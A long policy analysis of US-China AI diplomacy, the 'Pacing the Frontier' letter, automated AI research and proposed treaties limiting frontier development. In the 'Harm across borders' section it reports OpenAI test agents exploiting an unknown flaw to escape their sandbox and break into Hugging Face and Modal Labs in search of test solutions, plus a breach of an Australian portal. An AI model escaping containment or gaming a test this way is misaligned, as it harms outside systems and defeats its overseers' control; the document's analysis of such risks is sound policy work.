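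### Two accounts of one agreement

Xi then went to Washington for a three-day summit with Trump. Late on 25 September the White House published its list of results. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) summarises them. According to the list, the two countries would establish a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a communication channel for SI incidents. The next exchange in the dialogue would take place by November. They had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence".

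In the Chinese account, which War on the Rocks quotes, the two countries "can continue their dialogue on AI", discuss its dangers and advantages, and work together against its misuse. The Chinese government also affirmed that AI must stay under human control. The quoted passages do not give a date for the next exchange or use the American name for the dialogue. Two days after the summit, a reporter asked Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, whether the new dialogue marked a shift towards the American model. Guo still spoke of an "inter-governmental dialogue on AI" and said that the UN should be the main channel for governing the technology, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

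These differences are smaller than they look. Both governments confirmed the incident channel and said they would speed up work on military crisis communications, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported. They disagree mainly about how much they created. The United States describes a new institution with a deadline, while China describes the continuation of an existing conversation that is secondary to the UN. If the dialogue lapsed, the United States could point to a missed date, but China could say it had promised only to keep talking.

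Neither government has said which incidents would call for a message or what the message would have to contain. The channel was still not working by mid-November. Officials were relying largely on direct contact between senior people, according to Reuters reporting cited in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

### The Shenzhen meeting

According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said in a speech in New York on 10 November that the next summit, in Shenzhen, would advance the new dialogue. He also said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

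Trump and Xi met on 19 November and agreed to draw up an action plan for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). On AI, Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control, Global Times (2026) reported. The United States had not published its own account by the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

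These accounts do not show that the exchange due by November took place. The two presidents discussed AI, and a government could choose to count their conversation as an exchange of views. But Xi's reported remarks are about what the countries should do. Neither those remarks nor Bessent's after the trip describe a session of the dialogue, an exchange of testing methods or a working incident channel.

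The claim that the presidents agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI has even less support. It comes from BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), which does not attribute the phrase to anyone or describe the guardrails. Xi's reported remarks do not include the phrase. Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen on the same day that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026). But Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report that Trump said he and Xi both want regulations. He may have meant domestic rules, or been inconsistent. Without a text from either government, the guardrails are best treated as unconfirmed.

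Bessent did announce the unwritten understanding on military AI. He described it in two ways to the broadcaster CNBC on 20 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The first, broader version would require a person to take part whenever an AI system picked a target, while the second might only require a person to approve the start of an operation.

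Neither government has said how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The two governments would have to decide which actions count as major and how much a person must do to be "involved". An officer who approved an AI system's recommendations without reading them would be only nominally involved, like a researcher who signs off on unread code. The understanding concerns how armed forces use AI, so it doesn't limit which models either country can develop.

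### Why analysts call these confidence-building measures

The label fits because the channel and the dialogue would let each government learn more about the other without giving anything up. War on the Rocks compares them with agreements that the United States and the Soviet Union reached during their rivalry. In 1972 the two agreed on measures to reduce the risk of crises at sea. In 1987 they agreed to set up centres in the State Department and the Soviet defence ministry to exchange messages about nuclear risks, and in 2013 the centres took on cyber incidents as well. Even a voluntary practice can give early warning, because if a rival suddenly stops following it, something has changed.

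The Soviet comparison also shows what is still missing, because a naval officer can recognise a near-collision but no one has settled what counts as an AI incident. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system that required large AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and probably assign technical staff to do it. He thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent that gained unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shut down a hospital. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face might not meet Chan's threshold.

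Analysts also disagree about how far the talks could go beyond warnings. Triolo thinks the two governments could define red lines for cyber operations, biosecurity and the theft of models. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls this more than anyone can reasonably hope for in the next phase, and recommends regular meetings between technical experts in which neither side trades concessions. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* expects layered arrangements to emerge over at least one to two years, rather than a single arms-control treaty. It says cooperation would be difficult even with goodwill, because China has many agencies with a stake in AI but none with clear authority to evaluate frontier risks, and the American evaluation process is voluntary and incomplete. For example, an American expert who wanted to compare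 test results might not know whom to call.

The talks could cover automated research through the incident channel. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, told VOA that incidents fall into two groups: deliberate attacks that use AI, and accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research. If the governments adopted her second category, a laboratory whose research agents escaped its control might have to report it, and the other country might hear of it. A laboratory could still automate all of its research without reporting it, as long as nothing went wrong.

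## The case for a binding agreement and the objections to it

An incident channel is useful only once something has gone wrong. A binding agreement could make a laboratory slow down or stop before that point. The case for one rests on five premises:

1. Automated AI research could speed up AI progress sharply.
2. A sharp speed-up would create severe risks.
3. Those risks cross borders.
4. No company or state can afford to hold back alone.
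5. An agreement would cost less than the harm it averts.

All five have to hold. For example, someone who thinks runaway progress would be dangerous but that the United States could prevent it alone has reason to want an American law but not a treaty.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

More than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies made part of this case in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter published on 28 July 2026, though they asked for much less than a binding agreement. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them. They added that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. Their one request was for the US government to support international work on the technical means and rules needed to pace automated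 AI research.

The letter had 1,134 signatories on its first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and later had more than 1,300. A copy of the first day's list, which akrolsmir (2026) posted as *Pacing the Frontier*, shows that 267 of them withheld their names. The signatories include Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, four of the company's other co-founders, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and senior researchers at Google DeepMind and Meta. Blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a count from the first evening, which lists 546 signatories from Anthropic (roughly 10% of its staff), 350 from OpenAI (roughly 3%) and 199 from Google (roughly 2%). Mowshowitz noted that xAI was conspicuously missing. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies.

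Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories wanted tools for slowing AI development if it ever became necessary. This is closer to their request than the account by Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, which overstated it by describing them as urging the government to slow development. The signatories did not ask for a pause, a treaty or a compute cap, and they named no threshold at which development should slow.

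The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that they also disagreed with each other. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. John Schulman of Thinking Machines, another AI company, wanted laboratories to start designing them before the government got involved. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred a planned approach to a panicked one.

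The signatories see unreleased systems, so their concern deserves some weight. But IFP points out that the letter gives no specific justification for its claims, and about 96% of the staff at the three companies had not signed at the time of the count. Some critics think the signatories were too cautious. Nate Soares of MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about human extinction from AI, accused them of playing down the danger. Mowshowitz replied that the wording was deliberately vague so that people could sign without agreeing on how bad the risks were.

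### How much automation would speed up progress

More than 20 researchers made a fuller case in September 2026, writing in a personal capacity. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* summarises their paper. Only a few thousand people work on frontier AI research today. Companies can copy an AI system and run the copies in parallel, so full automation could add the equivalent of millions more, who would then help build better successors.

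A larger workforce would still need chips for its experiments. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* responds that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, so the same chips could support more research. Chan, Hinton and colleagues think the feedback could overcome such obstacles, but they do not treat an explosion as certain. Hardware limits, work that resists automation and diminishing returns could all slow or prevent an explosion, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report.

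Forecasters have given higher odds to automated AI research than to much faster AI progress. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, gave a 60% or higher chance that an AI system could build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. In a METR study of August 2025, now over a year old, experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute, which combines chips and algorithmic progress, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Skilled general forecasters gave 8%. These forecasts are compatible, since an AI system might take over the research without doing it much faster.

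The evidence of an actual speed-up is thin. Epoch AI's benchmarks showed none as of August 2026, although Anthropic's share of AI-led research had risen mostly in the preceding six months, and models built with that help may not have reached the benchmarks yet. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, therefore examined the feedback loop itself. They asked when progress would keep accelerating even if a company added no people and no chips. In their model this happens when three quantities multiply to more than 1:

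return to research × gain in research effort from better models × gain in models from better algorithms > 1

They set the return to research at 1. Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, while the people and chips used for research have also roughly tripled, so keeping up the pace has required three times the effort. For the last quantity they use 6.5, measured on Epoch AI's capability index. This means that tripling the efficiency of algorithms adds about seven points to a model's score:

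6.5 × ln(3) ≈ 7.1

To sustain the pace without extra people or chips, those seven points would have to triple research effort, which works out to about 15% more effort per point.

Nobody has measured the actual gain per point, so Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate from Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. If AI has since made Anthropic's staff four times as productive, as they estimate, the gain is about 9% per point, because 1.09^16 ≈ 4. At 15% per point, productivity would have risen more than ninefold.

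Even 9% is probably too high as an average, because the staff's estimate very likely exaggerates and people's labour is only one part of research. But the average also doesn't show the rising trend. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to AI systems that write code had grown 100-fold in six months. The calculation also leaves out the extra revenue that better models earn, which buys more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a paper in growth economics, treats this economic loop as one of two ways automation can offset diminishing returns. Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

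The case for an agreement applies even if AI progress speeds up only temporarily. If several years of progress came in one year and the pace then slowed, governments would still have little time to react. The speed-up might be confined to tasks that a computer can check, such as coding and mathematics, but it could still be dangerous because so much of hacking is checkable. A sharp speed-up is plausible, though current data do not show that one has begun.

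### The risks of a sharp speed-up

Chan, Hinton and colleagues describe three dangers. Capabilities could advance faster than society can adapt, making AI-enabled pandemics or attacks on critical infrastructure possible before defences are ready. People could lose control of research they no longer have time to oversee, and then of the systems it produces. A modest lead could become decisive, which would weaken checks and balances within and between states. Even the prospect of a decisive lead might provoke conflict.

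According to IFP, automating AI research could add to existing risks by bringing forward harms that would otherwise come later, perhaps much later, and by reducing human oversight. Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos, for example, brought a marked jump in hacking ability. In the most worrying scenario, jumps of that size would come every week or every day. Oversight would suffer even if each new system were no harder to supervise than the last, because people would have far more work to check. The position paper *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* attempts to estimate how much output people would have to supervise.

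A serious objection is that faster AI development would help defenders too. For example, a model that finds flaws in software can help the software's owner fix them. IFP answers that some fields may favour attackers. Current models can design working viral genomes and do much better than human virologists at answering questions about laboratory problems, but a vaccine still has to be tested in trials and manufactured, so defenders in such fields need more time more than they need more intelligent AI.

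A more basic objection is that nobody has observed these disasters. IFP concedes that the risks are hard to evaluate with existing evidence and calls the danger of concentrated power speculative. Waiting for proof is a poor policy for an engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of control, because the proof would come only when the disaster happened. It would be reasonable if the harm were gradual and reversible. But this reasoning can justify almost any precaution against a sufficiently terrible event, so it matters that some of the warning signs have already appeared.

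### Harm across borders

The break-in at Hugging Face in July is one of those signs. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on a set of hacking problems. The Decoder reports that the agents used a previously unknown software flaw to get from their closed test environment onto the internet, and that they concluded Hugging Face might store the solutions. They targeted Hugging Face and another company, Modal Labs, over four days, according to *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI* in The Indian Express. Stan (2026) writes in *The window for action may close* that about 1,200 agents reached the internet without authorisation. Anthropic and UK AISI have since reported similar but less elaborate incidents.

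OpenAI and Hugging Face are both headquartered in the United States, so this incident is better evidence that a test can escape a laboratory than that it can harm another country. But an agent on the internet can also reach systems in other countries. The reported breach of an Australian government portal by OpenAI agents is a clearer example of harm across borders.

Critics can reply that one company's poor containment calls for better containment, which a national law could require. IFP thinks domestic enforcement may be feasible today without new technology. But American law has large gaps. IFP notes that neither California's frontier AI law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face incident. Australia can't close those gaps, because a government can set conditions for products sold on its territory but has little power over tests in another country.

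Even so, the incidents alone justify fairly modest agreements. Shared security standards and a duty to notify the victim's government would address most of what went wrong without limiting how capable a model could become. The risk of a pandemic or a decisive military advantage is a stronger reason to limit development, because other countries would suffer the consequences however quickly the developer notified them.

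### Why nobody wants to hold back alone

Shantanu Jain of OpenAI, one of the letter's signatories, wrote that companies and countries will by default develop AI as fast as they can, even if humanity would be better off with slower development. The American lead in released models is only six to eight months, so a long pause by one company or by the whole country would probably end it.

Yet companies do sometimes stop. Stan reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after its agents escaped. Mowshowitz argues that moving staff and money into safety would benefit each laboratory individually, because they all underinvest in it. These examples show that some restraint is in a company's own interest, but not that a company would give up an advantage when its own systems were working well and the danger fell mainly on other people.

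A game with made-up numbers shows how the incentives depend on the size of the danger. Countries A and B each choose whether to restrain their AI development or race. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraining. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by restraining. A does better by racing either way, and so does B. They therefore both race and get 2 each, although they would each get 3 if both restrained. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

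Now suppose that racing causes a catastrophe with probability q, whether one country races or both do, and that the catastrophe lowers each country's payoff by 10. Each country's expected payoff then falls by 10q whenever at least one of them races.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 1 − 10q, 4 − 10q |
| A races | 4 − 10q, 1 − 10q | 2 − 10q, 2 − 10q |

If B restrains, A does better to restrain as well when:

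3 > 4 − 10q, or q > 0.1

If B races, A gets 1 − 10q by holding back and 2 − 10q by racing. Racing is better by 1 whatever the value of q, because the catastrophe is just as likely if A holds back. When q is above 0.1, then, each country does best by matching the other's choice. Each races only if it fears that the other will, so the problem is now a lack of trust rather than a temptation to cheat.

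How much trust A needs depends on the danger. Let p be the probability, in A's view, that B will restrain. Compared with racing, restraint gains A 10q − 1 if B restrains and costs it 1 if B races. Restraint therefore pays when:

p × (10q − 1) > 1 − p, or p > 1 ÷ (10q)

If q is 0.2, A has to think B is more likely than not to show restraint. If q is 0.5, a 20% chance that B will show restraint is enough. If q is 0.11, A needs to be about 91% sure that B will, and only very good verification could make A that sure.

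The result depends on each government's estimate of q. A government that puts q at 0.05 expects 3.5 from racing against a restrained rival and 3 from restraint, so it still has a reason to race. Promises and inspections would not change that unless they came with penalties or the government raised its estimate of the danger. If racing alone were worth 8 instead of 4, q would have to exceed 0.5 before restraint became the best reply to restraint. The warning that a modest lead could become decisive therefore makes a race more frightening but also makes winning it more attractive.

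The game assumes that a second racer does not make a catastrophe more likely, which makes holding back alone look worse than it may be. If a second racer does add to the danger, for instance because competition leads both sides to take fewer precautions, a country can reduce the danger by staying out. If staying out lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than 0.1, it is the better choice even when the rival races. The premise that no country should hold back alone is strongest when one reckless developer is enough to cause the catastrophe.

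### Benefits forgone and misused power

An agreement has drawbacks even if everyone complies with it. Chan, Hinton and colleagues expect an intelligence explosion to bring major scientific breakthroughs sooner. IFP warns that a decision to slow down should not be taken lightly, because more advanced AI could speed up economic growth and produce cures for diseases. Delaying a treatment would do irreversible harm to patients who die before it arrives.

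To include these benefits in the same game, suppose that faster progress is worth an extra 3 to both countries whenever either of them races. If both race, each now gets 5 before accounting for any catastrophe. An agreement that gives each country 3 is better for both only when q exceeds 0.2, and restraint is the best reply to restraint only when q exceeds 0.4. Someone who expects large benefits from AI can therefore take the risks seriously and still reasonably oppose an agreement.

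Advocates answer that pacing would not have to sacrifice most of the benefits. IFP thinks that paced automated research could still improve AI much faster than it improves today, and that society has yet to use a great deal of the value in existing models. This answer is strongest for a brief or narrow limit and much weaker for a long halt, because treatments that depend on more capable models would not arrive until the halt ended.

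A separate worry is that governments and companies could misuse regulation. To enforce limits on AI research, officials would need the power to inspect the world's most valuable companies and stop their work. A government could use that power against its critics or to help a favoured firm. Established companies could also lobby for rules that newer rivals can't afford to follow, and many of the people who asked for pacing tools work for established companies. IFP makes this danger a test of any policy, saying governments should avoid creating an apparatus that is likely to be misused, for example by concentrating power in a few firms.

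But an unregulated race could also concentrate power. If one company or government gained a decisive lead, courts and legislatures might no longer be able to restrain it. Both options therefore carry a risk to political freedom, and which risk is worse depends partly on the details of the agreement. A narrow limit that expires on a set date and is controlled by several states would be harder to abuse than a permanent agency with broad powers.

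Advocates also point out that governments could regulate AI even without an agreement. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition contributed to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If automated research caused visible harm, IFP expects voters to demand action and fears that politicians would respond with crude measures such as a ban on new data centres. Such a ban would slow research and deprive people of useful AI.

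That is a good argument for preparing early, which is less burdensome than a halt, but a weaker argument for binding limits now. Chan, Hinton and colleagues want governments to secure international agreements on pacing "if needed" and to develop the verification tools in advance. IFP recommends drafting guidelines for a rapid acceleration, but does not argue that the current level of automation justifies using them.

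## Proposed agreements and what each would limit

People who want binding rules disagree about what the rules should limit. Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would halt work on more capable general-purpose models by capping the compute used to train them. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty that would let developers keep training large models as long as public auditors were satisfied. Other proposals would reserve the most powerful models for a joint international project. Still others would set "red lines", here meaning limits on what a model can do, whatever its size. OpenAI published a proposal of this kind on 30 November 2026, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) made a similar one the same day, though neither is a draft treaty.

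| Design | What it limits | Trigger | Supervisor | First members | Main price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt (Scher and colleagues) | The size of training runs, and some AI research | 10^22 FLOP for monitoring, 10^24 for a ban | An Executive Council and its technical body | United States and China | No better general-purpose models, possibly for decades |
| Conditional treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | Development that auditors consider too risky | A compute threshold that AI safety institutes set | AI safety institutes | Must include the United States and China | Delays, disclosure to auditors, and dangers that audits miss |
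| Joint project | Who may build the most powerful models | 10^23 or 10^24 FLOP in two versions, a level of risk in another | The joint institution | Varies | Less competition, and great power in one institution |
| Capability limits (OpenAI, Amodei) | How capable a model may be before safeguards catch up | Test results | A government agency, in Amodei's version | Companies rather than states, so far | Disputes over tests, and results that may come too late |

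These designs differ widely in how much training compute they would allow. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. At 40% of their top speed, 100,000 H100s would take about 145 days to do that much computation. They would reach the 10^24 FLOP cap that Scher and colleagues propose in about seven hours.

### A halt with a compute cap

The draft by Scher and colleagues sorts training runs by size. Below 10^22 FLOP, a developer needs no permission. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer's government must report the run before it starts and let the supervising body see the training code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors then visit the site, and the run can begin only once both sides have approved it in writing. The inspectors check that the code uses only methods on an approved list, which connects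 the draft's training rules to its separate limits on research. During the run, the supervising body can ask for copies of the unfinished model and order a pause if it sees worrying abilities. Member states must ban runs above 10^24 FLOP.

Existing models are a harder problem. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025, many of them with open weights that no government can recall. The draft lets people keep using these models but caps any further training of them at 10^23 FLOP. Under its counting rules, fine-tuning counts as training, and a developer can't lower the total by switching to less precise arithmetic.

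The developer could not start the 5 × 10^26 FLOP run, because it is 500 times over the cap. The supervising body may grant exemptions for activities such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations, but a general-purpose model like Grok 4 would be unlikely to qualify. If the developer already had such a model, it could keep selling it and could train it further with up to one five-thousandth of the original compute.

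Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their figures are guesses and that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. They would rather limit capabilities directly, but no one can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. They therefore set the cap below the 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, partly to leave a margin for better algorithms. Their precedent for a limit below current levels is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. But developers can train a more capable model with 10^24 FLOP each year, whereas a warship's tonnage remained a rough guide to its power for years.

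A cap on training is of little use if nobody knows who has the chips, so each member would have 120 days to list every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and bring it into a declared site. It would then update the list at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would stay on the list until inspectors had certified their destruction, to prevent members from writing off working chips as scrap. Companies would keep ownership of their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move them to a larger site and use them remotely.

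The figure of 16 H100s fits the training thresholds. Scher and colleagues assume that the chips run at half their top speed in a low-precision format, which gives about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second for the whole cluster:

10^22 ÷ (1.6 × 10^16) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or about a week

10^24 ÷ (1.6 × 10^16) ≈ 63 million seconds, or about two years

Someone with an undeclared cluster of this size could therefore reach the monitoring threshold in a week, but would need two years to reach the cap and a thousand years to complete a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

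Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to a declared site, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Under the draft, members could normally sell chips to each other, since chips last only a few years, but selling chip-making machines would need the agreement of the whole Executive Council, because a state could otherwise join, build up a chip industry and then leave. The Council could also cap the number of AI chips made each year. If inspectors couldn't verify what a declared site was doing with its chips, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

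A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work, under a Director-General whom the Executive Council appoints for four years. The Council would decide by consensus, and any member could veto the technical body's decisions. Other countries could join the agreement, and the Council could invite some of them to its discussions, but they could vote only if it admitted them as members. Scher and colleagues argue that a small Council can respond faster. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but its status is disputed, so Scher and colleagues suggest that it follow the rules without signing, as it already does with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

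#### The costs its authors concede

Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would forgo useful AI capabilities, give up the American lead, and impose costs on industry and financial markets. Inspections could leak sensitive information, and a government could abuse its new powers over data centres and researchers. They still expect less abuse than without an agreement, because a private company that built ASI might leave ten or fewer people in control of it. That comparison depends on how likely anyone is to build ASI soon, since if nobody is close, the new powers would add a risk of abuse without preventing a worse one.

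They want the halt to last until ASI can be made safely, which could take decades. They consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable, and someone who shares that estimate may think decades of delay are justified. For someone who puts the chance at 0.1%, the same delay would avoid a danger a hundred times less likely.

As a compromise, the draft leaves existing chips in place so that people can keep using current AI, but a country that broke the agreement could then start a large training run quickly. If states instead destroyed the chips and stopped making them, Scher and colleagues think a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild.

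The design also assumes that states act before anyone trains a model that can do much of the work of AI research. Once such a model exists, states would also have to control inference, which Scher and colleagues say would require more invasive measures. The assumption is weaker now than when they wrote in 2025, because by August 2026 Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research, by the company's own measure.

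MIRI's May 2026 *Summary* of the draft suggests that governments adopt it in stages. The United States and China would begin by tracking chips within their borders and promising not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure channels between officials and give each other notice of major training runs, before negotiating verifiable limits. The incident channel that the two governments announced in September would fit this plan, but the published accounts of their talks do not mention advance notice of training runs.

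### A treaty that allows audited development

The treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues also uses a compute threshold, but only to determine which models need an audit. AI safety institutes, such as UK AISI, or other public bodies would test these models at intervals during development, with access to their inner workings. They could also require a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risks stay below a set level. If they found the risk unacceptable, the member states would have to make sure development paused.

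The treaty would cover developers as well as their models. Accredited private auditors could check whether a developer protects its models against theft, manages risk properly and has a strong safety culture. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) makes similar checks at nuclear sites by reading documents and interviewing staff. Cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much compute each customer used. Ideally, the treaty would also cover military models, which would be a large concession for any government.

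Scholefield and colleagues would let the institutes set the threshold. In the other proposed international agreements they review, the threshold ranges from 10^21 FLOP, in a treaty by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, to 10^25, in one by the campaign group PauseAI. A 2023 executive order by Joe Biden, which Trump has revoked, required American developers to report runs above 10^26. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP exceeds all of these. Its developer could still go ahead, but would have to give government testers access to the model several times over the 145 days and stop if they were not satisfied.

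The tests are the weak point. Scholefield and colleagues report that UK AISI says its own evaluations can't currently certify a model as safe. Small changes in how testers phrase a question can alter the result. By comparison, the US nuclear regulator's goal for new reactors is a chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 per year. Nobody can yet confidently calculate a comparable figure for a frontier model.

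Because these tests are so uncertain, the outcome may depend on whether danger or safety has to be proved. Luca Righetti, whose work Scholefield and colleagues review, wants tests that could convince policymakers of a danger, such as a randomised trial of whether AI enables non-experts to make a biological weapon. A developer could carry on until such a trial had produced a worrying result. Miotti and Wasil would require the developer to show that its model is safe, though they accept that nobody can fully do this yet. Under a strict reading of their rule, no frontier model would pass, and the conditional treaty would become a halt. Scholefield and colleagues' treaty is closer to Miotti and Wasil's, because it requires the institutes to "be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk.

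Each country might also end up auditing its own companies. The deepest tests require secret information, so an institute may be able to run them only on models from its own country. China would then have to accept an American institute's word that an American model was safe, and the United States would have to accept a Chinese institute's word about Chinese models. The British and American institutes have tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic together, but those two countries are allies. China had no official national institute when Scholefield and colleagues wrote in 2025, although five Chinese organisations did similar work between them. This treaty would burden most developers much less than a halt, but a rival would have less reason to trust it.

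Robert Trager and colleagues propose a variant in which an international organisation certifies countries instead of models. To be certified, a country would have to follow the organisation's standards and restrict its trade in AI products with uncertified countries. This would give governments a commercial reason to join, and the organisation would not need to audit every model itself.

### Joint projects and international ownership

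The Baruch Plan is the best-known attempt to put a dangerous technology under international ownership. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented it to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission in June 1946. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every nuclear activity with military potential, and would license and inspect the rest. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. No country could use a veto to protect itself from punishment for violations. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the bombs first and refused to give up its veto. The plan never took effect, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

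A joint AI project could fail for the same reasons. The American government would probably want inspections in place before it shared its best models. China might see little point in opening its data centres until it had some say over American development. Unlike Baruch, Scher and colleagues would allow a veto, which may make their agreement easier for both countries to sign but harder to enforce against either.

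Scholefield and colleagues describe three AI versions, and the 5 × 10^26 FLOP run would fare differently under each:

- Miotti and Wasil would allow only a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) to develop models above 10^24 FLOP. The developer would have to leave the run to the consortium.
- Tolga Bilge would give a Joint AI Safety Laboratory everything above 10^23 FLOP, but would ban all runs above 2.5 × 10^25. The run is 20 times over that limit, so even the joint laboratory could not carry it out.
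- Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues use levels of risk. A joint laboratory would take over once a model's risk exceeded a "tolerable" level, and nobody could proceed past an "unacceptable" one until adequate safety and control methods existed. What happened to the run would depend on how regulators rated it.

A joint laboratory ends the race between its members, but its models would not be safer just because several governments owned them. Scholefield and colleagues would therefore subject an international laboratory to the same audits as a company. They also think sharing the benefits of AI and offering access to trade would attract more countries than a joint research programme would.

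CERN, the European physics laboratory founded in 1954, offers a peacetime model. It lets countries share the cost of machines that few could afford alone, and it publishes its results. But any country may still build its own particle accelerator. An AI laboratory on the same model would limit nobody unless a separate rule banned rival training runs, and publishing its methods would help its competitors.

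Intelsat, a satellite communications organisation founded in 1964, was structured more like a business. Its members held ownership shares and votes in proportion to their investment, and the American member, Comsat, started with about 61%. A similar arrangement might appeal to the United States, which would keep most of the control and revenue, but it would be much less attractive to China. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and helped found a rival, Intersputnik, in 1971.

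Any version that gives the project a monopoly would also take a business away from some of the world's most valuable companies. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could use its constitutional power to take private property, with compensation, to bring chips into monitored sites. Compensating companies for the loss of a whole frontier model business would cost far more. The project would also give one institution the kind of power that many advocates of an agreement fear a single company might gain.

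### Capability limits without a compute figure

OpenAI wants limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, write that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control over the future. Developers would need sufficient safeguards to pass each limit, and the limits could rise as safeguards improved and people became more capable. The first limit would depend on whether a developer can reliably monitor what its model does, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The proposal builds on a 22 November essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI argues that pausing training in September put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that common standards would let a company be careful without falling behind.

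Amodei proposes an American law. He considers a halt neither feasible nor desirable, and he prefers capability thresholds to compute caps, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, for which he gives no figures. If a model passed one without a matching improvement in safety, the authorities could block its training or deployment. Companies would have to assess the risks when they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and before releasing one. He would also limit automated research by making companies wait before using a much more capable model to develop the next one.

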